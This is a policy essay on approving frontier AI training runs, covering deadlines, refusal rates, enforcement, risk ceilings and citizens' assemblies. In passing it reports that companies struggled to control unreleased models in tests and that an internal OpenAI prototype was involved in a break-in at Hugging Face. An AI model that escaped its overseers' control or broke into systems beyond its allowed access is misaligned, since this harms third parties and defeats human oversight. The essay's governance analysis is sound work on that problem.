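The best-known evidence on rushing comes from drug approval. Since 1992 the FDA has collected fees from drug companies and, in return, agreed to deadlines for its reviews. Missing a deadline does not mean the drug is automatically approved, but the agency tries hard to meet it, partly because Congress must renew the fees every five years. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that approvals bunched just before the deadlines. Drugs approved in the two months before their deadlines had 5.5 times the odds of later withdrawal for safety reasons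 as drugs approved at other times. They also had 4.4 times the odds of a later "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind. Withdrawals are rare, so the withdrawal estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 27.8.

FDA staff disputed the finding in the same journal. They said the study's data contained errors and their own analysis showed no significant difference. Carpenter and colleagues corrected the data and maintained that the pattern remained. Carpenter reported it again with other co-authors in 2012. Showing that the deadline caused the problems is harder, because drugs that are difficult to judge may both take longer to review and turn out worse.

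Faster review also had large benefits. In another 2008 study, Philipson and colleagues estimated that earlier access to drugs under the 1992 law saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs approved under it and later withdrawn caused the loss of at most 56,000. The ratio of benefit to harm could be much worse for a training run, because withdrawing the model might not stop the harm.

An AI board would face the most pressure if the run could proceed by default once the deadline passed. Members still unsure on the last day would have to refuse the run or let it begin. The law could allow them one 20-day extension if they published their reasons. The extension would cost the developer at most $144 million in idle chips.

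## When an approval would change nothing

A board can meet every deadline and still make no difference to what developers train. Its approval matters only if six conditions hold:

1. The body can refuse.
2. It decides before the developer has committed most of the money.
3. It has the relevant facts.
4. Its decision covers the activity that creates the risk.
5. Someone can enforce the decision.
6. The prospect of a decision affects what developers propose.

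### Why each condition is needed

Suppose Congress adopted OpenAI's blueprint but moved the government's evaluation from before release to before training. Officials would see the plan for the example run early and with all the evidence, but they could only recommend changes. In its markup of the blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology likens such an evaluator to "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement". (A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses.) Bad publicity might persuade a developer to fix a small fault, but probably not to give up a run it expects to earn billions.

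Austria's vote on Zwentendorf failed only the second condition, because the plant was already finished. Voters still rejected it, so refusal is possible even at a late stage, though it is expensive by then.

Judges on the US surveillance court could refuse a request before any spying began, and officials had to obey their decision, but the judges approved applications containing errors they could not see.

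Monterey Park's voters banned data centres before construction, and the city can enforce the ban through building permits. But the ban covers the wrong activity for a decision about AI, because it restricts construction in one city and a developer can train the same model in another town.

Suppose a board refuses the example run under a law whose only penalty is the July FRONTIER Act's fine of $1 million a day. The fines would add 14% to the developer's computing bill, and a developer willing to pay them could train the model anyway.

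The sixth condition fails when developers can't tell what the body requires. If a board refused one run in 20 but published neither a standard nor its reasons, the other 19 developers would have nothing to adapt to, so their runs would be no safer than before. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, similarly called the clearance of GPT-5.6 "opaque, almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS. This condition is less essential than the others, since such a board would still stop some runs.

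### What a low refusal rate means

A body that approves nearly everything looks like a rubber stamp. According to The Washington Times (2018), the surveillance court rejected only 21 applications in roughly its first 40 years. In 2017 it rejected 26 in full and 50 in part.

Some of that increase may come from a change in counting. The Department of Justice counts final applications, while the U.S. Courts' administrative office counts proposed ones, including those the government withdraws after a judge signals they will fail. The office's yearly *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities* also shows how many applications the judges modified. In 2017 they modified 391 of 1,614, or 24%, and rejected about 5% in whole or in part.

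A regulator that never refuses an application may still be doing its job. In 1960 the FDA had only 60 days to reject a new drug, which *Certified Safe* describes as a weakness of the law at the time. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer who reviewed thalidomide, kept telling the company applying to sell it that its evidence was incomplete. The company withdrew its application in 1962, after doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects, so the FDA's most famous success would not appear in a count of refusals.

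More recent figures show the same pattern. Between 2011 and 2020, the FDA approved about 91% of applications to sell new drugs, according to the industry group BIO. But only about 8% of the drugs that entered human trials won approval. Companies had dropped most of the others before applying.

### Carpenter's account of anticipation

Carpenter and Ting modelled how this happens in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*. In their model, a company knows more about its product than the regulator does. It can apply for approval, give up, or run a test whose result the regulator will see. Testing and applying both cost money, and the regulator has a higher standard than the company. Because the company can predict the decision, it doesn't apply when it has no chance of approval.

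This simplified example uses their formulas with invented numbers. Suppose 100 companies each have one product, and a product's quality is its true chance of passing a test. Half the companies privately estimate that chance at 40% and half at 30%, and each estimate carries as much weight as ten earlier trials. The regulator wants at least 41% but can't tell the two groups apart. Each company runs one test.

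- **Passes.** About 35 products pass, 20 from the better group and 15 from the weaker one.
- **New estimates.** A pass raises the estimates to 5/11 (45%) and 4/11 (36%). The 35 products average just under 42%, so the regulator approves them all.
- **Failures.** The other 65 products are now clearly below the standard, and their owners give up.

The refusal rate is zero, although the prospect of refusal has kept 65 products off the market. But 15 of the 35 approved products, or 43%, fall short of the standard. Carpenter and Ting conclude more generally that the regulator can deter the worst products but can't screen out those just below its standard. An AI board should likewise expect few reckless applications and many that barely pass.

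Drug companies respond to each other's bad news. When a setback at the FDA cuts one company's share price by 10%, other companies abandon their own projects at a 3 to 4% higher rate that month and the next. This isn't always good for patients, since some of the abandoned drugs might have worked.

Approval rates can also mislead people about favouritism. In *Protection without Capture*, Carpenter (2004) asks whether large companies might do better even without capturing the regulator. Established AI developers can support their forecasts better, so a higher approval rate for OpenAI than for a newcomer would be a reason to investigate, but not proof of capture.

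### Telling a rubber stamp from a deterrent

The best evidence of the board's influence is what developers planned before they dealt with it. If the board kept first drafts and withdrawn applications, outsiders could see whether developers had added security or reduced the size of a run in response to the board's questions. They could also check whether other developers changed their plans after a refusal. If developers did neither, the board would have little influence beyond the runs it refused.

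A second group of experts could also review a random sample of cases and decide them again without knowing what the board decided. If the second group would have refused many of the runs the board approved, the board is too lenient.

Test applications are a harsher check. In 2007 investigators from the US Government Accountability Office invented two companies and applied for licences to buy radioactive material. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission granted one in 28 days without visiting the company. The investigators withdrew their Maryland application after officials there said they would inspect the site first, so Maryland stopped a bad application without refusing it.

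One year without a refusal would prove little. If one run in 20 should be refused, a board that reviews 36 runs a year would still have a 16% chance of seeing none of them in that year. Two years without a refusal would be more suspicious, because the chance falls to about 2.5%.

### When the money is already committed

Developers commit to hardware long before they plan a particular run. Renting the example run's 100,000 chips for four years would cost about $10.5 billion, and the run accounts for only 7% of that. A body that rules on single runs will therefore always decide after the developer has made the larger commitment. This is less serious than it was at Zwentendorf, because a reactor that isn't allowed to start is useless, while the chips can still serve customers or train an approved model.

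The $720 million for the run itself matters more. Refusing cannot recover money already spent, so the board should count only the cost that remains. That cost falls as training continues, which makes approval easier to justify. Suppose the finished model would bring benefits of $1 billion, and the board puts its expected harm at $500 million. Before training, the benefits exceed the computing cost by only $280 million, so the board should refuse. By the end of day 31, less than $500 million of the computing cost remains. The benefits now exceed the remaining cost and expected harm combined, so a rational board would approve the run, although the danger is the same.

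A developer that asks late can win an approval it would not have won at the start. Finland's old nuclear law addressed this problem by barring large commitments before parliament voted. A law on AI could let developers buy chips and power freely but forbid contracts that tie them to one unapproved run.

### Training in another country

A refusal also achieves little if the developer can carry out the run abroad. In 2025 OpenAI and several partners announced a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, which would have enough power for six runs the size of the example. The law should cover every company headquartered in the United States, wherever it trains, because a law limited to training on American soil would not apply to those runs.

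The supply of chips gives governments further influence. Belfield points out that many steps in making advanced AI chips depend on one to three companies worldwide, while each item on the international control list for dual-use nuclear goods has 6 to 59 manufacturers. He proposes selling advanced chips only to countries whose rules meet a common standard. This would do less to restrain China, which makes some of its own chips.

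Let q be the chance that someone beyond the law's reach trains a similar model after a refusal, and r the danger of that run relative to the one refused. Refusal reduces the total risk only if q × r is below 1. If q is 60% and the two runs are equally dangerous, refusal removes 40% of the risk. If the second run is twice as dangerous, refusal raises it by 20%. Lawfare describes an objection that even voluntary review could turn into licensing, slow American developers and give China the lead. People who think this makes the world less safe are in effect assuming that q is close to 1 and r is above 1. Neither number is known, and the formula leaves out the value of the extra time before the second run.

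### Models that stay inside the company

Approval at release can miss the most dangerous models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to control them in tests. One proposal under discussion is to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

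A release board would then examine only the weaker models. The company could still profit from a stronger model by using it internally for research, as an Anthropic mathematician did to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

Legislators can overlook this gap. On the day in July when OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill to set up testing before deployment, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Such a law would not have covered the internal prototype involved in the break-in unless "deployment" included a company's own tests.

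### Approval as cover

An approval that changes nothing can still do harm, because people may trust the model more. *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2009) models how a regulator's approval affects consumers' confidence in a product. More confidence is useful if the approval reflects real safety. But if a review makes each use of a model 20% less dangerous and the review's reputation leads people to use the model 50% more, total harm rises by 20%.

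An approval that would change nothing is worse when industry influences the standards behind it. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a government body that applies standards written by companies gives them official credibility, and it prefers a more modest body.

Approval can also blur who is responsible when something goes wrong. In July 2026 a White House official said that the government did not approve AI releases, while two people familiar with the matter said it was dictating who could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026)). If one of those users had caused a disaster, the company could have blamed the government for choosing the customers, and the government could have said that the company made the decision. If voters had approved the training run in a referendum, the company and the government could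 both have blamed the voters.

Courts have treated approval as protection from lawsuits in some cases but not in others. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that FDA approval of a medical device blocked most state lawsuits over its safety, but in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) it held that approval of a drug did not. The difference came mainly from the statutes, so Congress can settle the question for AI in advance. It should say that approval of a training run is no defence against a claim for damages, although a court may consider how well the developer followed the conditions.

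### Detecting runs and enforcing decisions

A regulator has four main ways to find out whether a developer has started an unapproved run or broken the conditions of an approved one.

| Source | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip records | Who owns enough advanced chips for a large run | They don't show what the chips are doing |
| Data-centre reports | How much power a site draws and how busy its chips are | A busy site may be serving customers |
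| Inspection | Whether the chips, dates and precautions match the permit | Inspectors visit few sites, and not for long |
| Whistleblowers | What staff plan and how they use models internally | Nobody can count on one coming forward |

The four sources together are more likely to detect an unapproved run than any one of them alone. Suppose their individual chances of detecting it are 70%, 60%, 30% and 40%. If they failed independently, all four would miss it only 5% of the time. The real figure would be higher, because inspectors would choose sites partly from the same chip records. Detection could also come late, since a quarterly report might arrive when the example run was nearly over.

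Inspectors are better at checking declared activity than at finding undeclared activity. Before 1991, international inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites but missed its secret weapons programme. Large training runs should be easier to find because they need so much hardware and electricity. Belfield acknowledges that they would become harder to find if much better algorithms reduced the computing needed, or if developers learned to spread training over many smaller sites.

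Internal use is hardest to detect from outside, so whistleblowers matter most there. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found in 2010 that employees had exposed 17% of them, while the Securities and Exchange Commission had exposed 7%. In healthcare, where the law often pays people who report fraud against the government, employees had exposed 41%. An AI law could offer similar rewards, and it would also have to define which reports it protects. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that OpenAI's blueprint covers warnings of "severe risks" but does not define the term.

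Detecting an illegal run is useful only if the penalty outweighs the gain. If the run would earn $1 billion and the chance of punishment is 90%, the fine must exceed $1.1 billion. An order to stop the run is better, because a fine can't undo a catastrophe. The regulator should be able to give that order to both the developer and the data centre's operator, and to cut off the developer's supply of new chips.

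### Four procedures compared

The table judges each procedure by the project it dealt with. Environmental review here means the American kind, as applied to ordinary construction.

| Condition | US release clearance | Cambridge board | Zwentendorf vote | Environmental review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can refuse | Partly: export controls were binding, requests were not | Partly: the board advised, the council could ban | Yes | No: it only informs the decision |
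| Before most of the money | No: after training | Partly: before Harvard's laboratory, after MIT's | No: the plant was finished | Usually |
| Relevant facts | Partly: mainly cyberattack skill | Yes: both sides testified | Yes, broadly | Partly: many forecasts are vague |
| Covers the risk | Partly: public release, not internal use | Partly: only inside the city | Yes | Partly: mainly physical effects |
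| Enforceable | Partly | Yes: fines and closure | Yes | Partly: courts can order more study |
| Affects proposals | Partly: OpenAI made changes, but the standard is secret | Yes: Biogen planned around the rules | Yes: a nuclear ban followed | Yes: sponsors reduce damage to avoid a full study |

Adding up the answers would be misleading because the conditions are not equally important. A body that can't refuse, covers the wrong activity or can't enforce its decision doesn't reduce the danger unless developers change their plans voluntarily. Deciding late or without all the facts makes a good decision less likely but not impossible. Cambridge does well on these conditions partly because its council could turn the board's advice into law.

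The US clearance gets an outright "no" only on timing, but secrecy weakens several of its other answers. The White House order classifies the tests for dangerous cyber skills, and Just Security notes that the order doesn't expressly state the purpose of the government's 30 days of access. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) adds that the public still doesn't know which models the finished framework covers. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents about the framework and reached an agreement with the administration in September, but the administration then declined to produce the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

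In an earlier article for the Center for American Progress, Conner asks Congress to require disclosure, give companies access to the courts and perhaps give itself the power to override a restriction. These changes would let developers learn the standard and challenge its misuse, but the decision would still come after training.

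## Dividing the decision between the public and a regulator

The public could decide how much risk it will accept and leave a regulator to apply that limit to each training run. One public decision, called a standing mandate, would then cover many runs, and lay people would not have to judge each developer's forecasts. The regulator would still have a good deal of discretion, because nobody can measure the risk of a run precisely.

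### Two proposals from 2026

*What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026), an essay published in August, separates four tasks that people often group together. Xiyue thinks assemblies are well suited to deciding how much risk a society will bear for the things it values, and to reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. Xiyue thinks assemblies are poorly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which requires speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes access to hazardous information. In an emergency, the essay argues, officials should choose the response within bounds that an assembly helped to set beforehand.

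Xiyue has incidents and emergencies in mind more than training, but the same division would work for the example run. One assembly would set the limit before the developer applied, the regulator would judge the forecasts, and a later assembly would check how the regulator had used its power. The hardest part is expressing an acceptable level of risk so that a regulator can apply it, and Xiyue doesn't explain how to do that.

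*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a more definite institution, the People's AI Constitution Council. A constitution is a document that sets out the values a model should follow, like the one Anthropic writes for Claude. The council would have 100 members, chosen by lot to serve for two years. After a three-month briefing, they would select three constitutions from those submitted by developers, research groups and members of the public who had collected 100,000 signatures. The government would buy only models that followed one of the three. CAISI, the government testing office, would assess the candidate constitutions and could reconvene the council if new capabilities made a constitution inadequate.

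This would affect how a developer trains a model, but not whether it may train one, how large the run is or how well it protects the weights. The example run could go ahead under any of the three constitutions, or under none if the developer gave up federal contracts. Frazier expects few developers to turn down government business. That is plausible for products but irrelevant to models that stay inside the company.

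### Sizewell B and tolerable risk

British nuclear regulators have applied published limits on risk for decades. The policy began with an inquiry into Sizewell B, a reactor proposed for the Suffolk coast. Frank Layfield, a planning lawyer, heard evidence from January 1983 to March 1985. His report, *Sizewell B Public Inquiry* (Layfield, 1987), supported the reactor but found that people had too little information to understand how officials judged nuclear safety. It recommended that the safety regulator publish guidelines on tolerable risk, so that the public, experts and Parliament could respond to them.

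The government approved Sizewell B in March 1987, before the guidelines existed. The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, published them in February 1988 as *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations*, invited comments, and revised them in 1992 after an inquiry into another station, Hinkley Point C. Under the guidelines, a risk is tolerable if people live with it to gain some benefit while expecting someone to keep reducing it, and acceptable if they are prepared to take it more or less as it is.

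| Yearly chance of death | What it applies to | Similar risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | The most that workers should ordinarily face | High-risk jobs in mining |
| 1 in 10,000 | The most any member of the public should face from one large plant | Traffic accidents |
| 1 in 100,000 | Benchmark for the public near a new nuclear station | Work in the safest industries |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Broadly acceptable | Gas fires and explosions at home |

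A regulator refuses a plant whose risk is above the tolerable limit, and asks for no further improvements if the risk is below the broadly acceptable level. Between those levels, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means paying for every safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Suppose an extra cooling pump would prevent an expected 0.1 deaths over a plant's life, and the regulator values preventing a death at £10 million, so the benefit is £1 million. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the pump if it cost £3 million, but the regulator might well require it at a plant whose risk is near the tolerable limit.

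A decision about one project can become a general rule, as happened with the benchmark for new nuclear stations. Michael Barnes, who led the Hinkley Point inquiry, concluded that the new reactor would be acceptable if nobody nearby faced a yearly risk above 1 in 100,000. The executive then adopted his figure for all new stations but kept the looser limit for other industries.

A limit on each person's risk would suit AI badly because it doesn't account for how many people are exposed. A yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000 for each of 5,000 people living near a plant means one death every two years on average. The same risk for 340 million Americans means 34,000 deaths a year. For accidents that could harm a whole society, the Health and Safety Executive looked at other large hazards, such as the overtopping of the Thames Barrier. It concluded that where people had little choice, they might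 tolerate at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of such an accident each year, and that the aim should be a chance below 1 in 5,000.

In 1988 the executive also suggested limiting a whole programme of reactors to one considerable accident in 10,000 years. By 1992 it considered a maximum number of reactors difficult or impossible to specify, because rival companies would propose them and the government would decide on them one at a time. It therefore limited the risk of a major accident at each plant. AI regulators would face the same difficulty because several developers would apply separately.

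The British public contributed evidence and comments, but officials set the numerical limits. The policy therefore shows that a regulator can work with published limits, but it does not show that a citizens' assembly can set them. The regulator also has some freedom in applying them. ONR, which now regulates British nuclear sites, instructs its assessors in its guidance to use numerical targets that are not legal limits.

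### Who sets the limit for AI now?

CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* found that government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk in nuclear energy, aviation, food and medicines. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI developers' own safety frameworks mostly define thresholds by what a model can do instead of by the chance of harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no developer that expressed its risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. xAI named a level of harm from misuse, more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but not the probability a regulator would also need to decide which runs to refuse.

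Many developers also compare a new model only with existing ones. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can then rise unnoticed, because the baseline changes with each new model. If each generation is allowed to be 10% more dangerous than the last, the tenth could be about 2.6 times as dangerous as the starting point. A fixed ceiling on risk would prevent this.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) argues that regulators should set the limit through democratically legitimate processes. It offers a sample limit of a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The public might well choose a stricter limit. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports a survey of 933 Australians in which 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Half would not accept even a 1%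 risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. Respondents had not heard evidence or worked through the downsides of refusing, so an assembly might choose differently. But their answers suggest it would not simply endorse the risks that developers now take.

### A ceiling for the example run

Suppose an assembly defines a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10,000 people, and limits the chance of one from all American frontier models combined to 1 in 5,000 per year. This is the British target for large accidents. Over the rest of the century, the limit would allow a total chance of about 1.5%.

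The regulator has to divide the ceiling among developers. It keeps a tenth in reserve and splits the rest equally among the 18 models American developers are expected to train in a year. It counts each model's risk over one year of use, so each model may create a yearly risk of at most 1 in 100,000.

The developer of the example run submits estimates from three independent forecasters: 1 in 10 million, 1 in 300,000 and 1 in 10,000. The highest is 1,000 times the lowest. If the regulator trusts the forecasters equally, its verdict depends on how it combines their estimates.

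| Rule | Figure used | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Middle estimate | 1 in 300,000 | Approve |
| Average | About 1 in 29,000 | Refuse |
| Upper bound | 1 in 10,000 | Refuse |
| Return disputed cases to the public | The whole range | A citizens' panel decides |

Using the middle estimate is the most lenient rule, and the result doesn't depend on how high the worst estimate is. If all 18 models had the same three estimates, every one would pass, although their average risks would add up to about three times the assembly's ceiling. The average fits a shared ceiling better because averages can be added, but one pessimist can determine the result. Here the highest estimate accounts for 97% of the average.

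An upper bound is the most cautious rule, but it would block almost any run that experts do not understand well. It also rewards a developer for finding forecasters who claim to be very certain. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* collected judgements from more than 270 experts, so a regulator could choose forecasters by lot from a similar pool instead of letting the developer pick them.

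The choice of rule also affects what the developer does next. Suppose the developer improves security and the pessimist lowers the estimate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50,000 in response. The average falls to about 1 in 128,000, so the run now passes under the averaging rule but still fails under the upper-bound rule.

If disputed cases go back to the public, which seems the fairest rule, "disputed" needs a narrow definition. If it covered every run whose estimates fell on both sides of the limit, nearly all 36 decisions a year might go back, and the mandate would save little time. The regulator could instead refer a run only when the median and mean estimates fall on opposite sides of the limit, as they do here. If that happened in a third of cases, the standing panel of 600 people described earlier could hear all 12, with 50 members on each and nobody serving twice.

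The panel could decide whether and on what conditions the benefits of this run justified accepting a risk that experts disagreed about, even though it could not work out which forecaster was right.

### Other ways to divide the decision

**An assembly before a referendum.** An assembly can study a question and draft a proposal for everyone to vote on. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended replacing the constitutional ban on most abortions, and 66% of voters agreed to remove it the following year. An assembly's proposal can still fail. In British Columbia, 160 citizens proposed a new voting system in 2004, but it won 57.7% of the vote in a referendum that required 60%. The combination would suit a decision on the ceiling better than one on a single run, because a year of preparation is reasonable for the ceiling. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* favours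 a global assembly combined with local referendums, but recommends starting with an online consultation because time may be short.

**Parliamentary override of a board.** A licensing board could rule on each run, and elected politicians could reverse its decision within, say, 30 days. In most parliamentary systems a simple vote would be enough. In the United States, the president could veto the reversal. Congress has a similar power over arms sales, and in 2019 both houses voted to block sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. President Trump vetoed the resolutions, and the Senate fell short of the two-thirds majority needed to override him. Letting politicians reverse approvals adds a safeguard, but if they can also reverse refusals, a developer with $720 million at stake has more people to lobby.

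**A citizen power to call in a run.** British ministers can call in a planning application, which takes the decision away from the local council. Citizens could have a similar power over training runs. If 100,000 people signed a petition within 20 days of an application, the run would go to the standing panel, which would decide within another 30 days. The panel would then decide on the example run by late February, more than four months before training was due to start.

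In a country the size of the United States, the threshold would be only about 0.04% of eligible voters. If signatures cost $5 each, a rival could force a hearing for $500,000, less than the cost of leaving the example run's chips idle for two hours. A limit of six call-ins a year would protect the panel from overload, but a rival could use them up on harmless runs. A better safeguard would be to let the panel dismiss a weak petition after reading a short summary from each side.

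**Automatic approval within set limits.** American rocket launch licensing works partly this way. *Upper bounds on tolerable uncertainty and risk* lists the federal limits for each launch, including a maximum of 0.0001 expected casualties among the public. A licensed operator can repeat similar launches without a new licence each time. An AI developer could likewise start a training run after filing its plan if the run used less than 10^27 operations, inspectors had approved the data centre, and the developer's previous model had not shown any capability on a published list.

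This arrangement is the fastest and the easiest for developers to plan around. Its weakness is that limits on each project do not cap the total risk. If the number of models tripled to 54 and each stayed just within 1 in 100,000, the combined yearly chance would be about 1 in 1,850, well above the assembly's ceiling. The regulator would have to lower the limit for each model as the number grew.

### Does the technical judgment swallow the value judgment?

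Critics can object that the public would only choose a number, while the regulator would make the real decision by choosing how to estimate the risk. British nuclear regulation gives this objection some support. Engineers could not calculate the effect of every human error, so the Health and Safety Executive judged that such factors would raise the chance of a large release by less than a factor of ten. In the example, a tenfold allowance would raise the middle estimate to 1 in 30,000, and the run would fail even under the most lenient rule.

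In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), 166 specialists rated statements from -2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). They feared that companies would play down risks to stay within a limit (1.44) and thought that reliable methods of estimating risk were lacking (1.23). Their average rating was exactly zero for automatically barring deployment of a model that exceeded a risk limit. They preferred that panels of governments, companies, academics and affected people set thresholds, but valued the general public's input less than researchers'.

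In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) recommend that risk estimates inform decisions without determining them. They would use risk limits mainly to help set capability thresholds, which are easier to test. An assembly could set a capability threshold alongside a ceiling. For example, if a model can break into well-defended networks, the assembly could bar any developer from training a successor unless the new model's test network has no route to the internet. Inspectors can check that condition without knowing the probability of a catastrophe.

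The objection is therefore strong against a mandate that is only a single number, but weaker if the assembly also chooses how to combine conflicting estimates, how much to allow for unknown faults, and who picks the forecasters. Specialists can explain what each option would have meant for past runs, and the members can then choose among the options.

### Is this still public approval of a run?

Under a standing mandate, the public approves a class of runs, and the regulator decides whether the example run belongs to it. In Ovadya and colleagues' Democracy Levels framework, the public could have binding power over the limit but none over the run itself. This will not satisfy people who believe that everyone exposed to a serious risk deserves a say in each case.

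The public loses most from dividing the decision with a regulator when a run raises a question the assembly never considered, for example because it uses a new method or continues without human supervision. The assembly's earlier agreement does not cover that question, just as a patient's consent to a course of treatment does not cover a different operation.

Mandates also become outdated. In a Commons debate recorded in Hansard (1987), an MP complained that the Sizewell report was out of date because the inquiry had closed before the Chernobyl disaster. In AI the problem would arise sooner. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, a two-year mandate, like the terms on Frazier's council, could end up covering runs 25 times the size of any that the members who set it had considered.

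A legislature could make each mandate lapse after a year and not cover runs more than three times larger than those the assembly had studied. If the assembly did not renew the mandate in time, new runs would go to the standing panel until it did. The regulator would then decide alone only on fairly familiar runs, and the public would still vote, through the panel, on unfamiliar, disputed or called-in runs.
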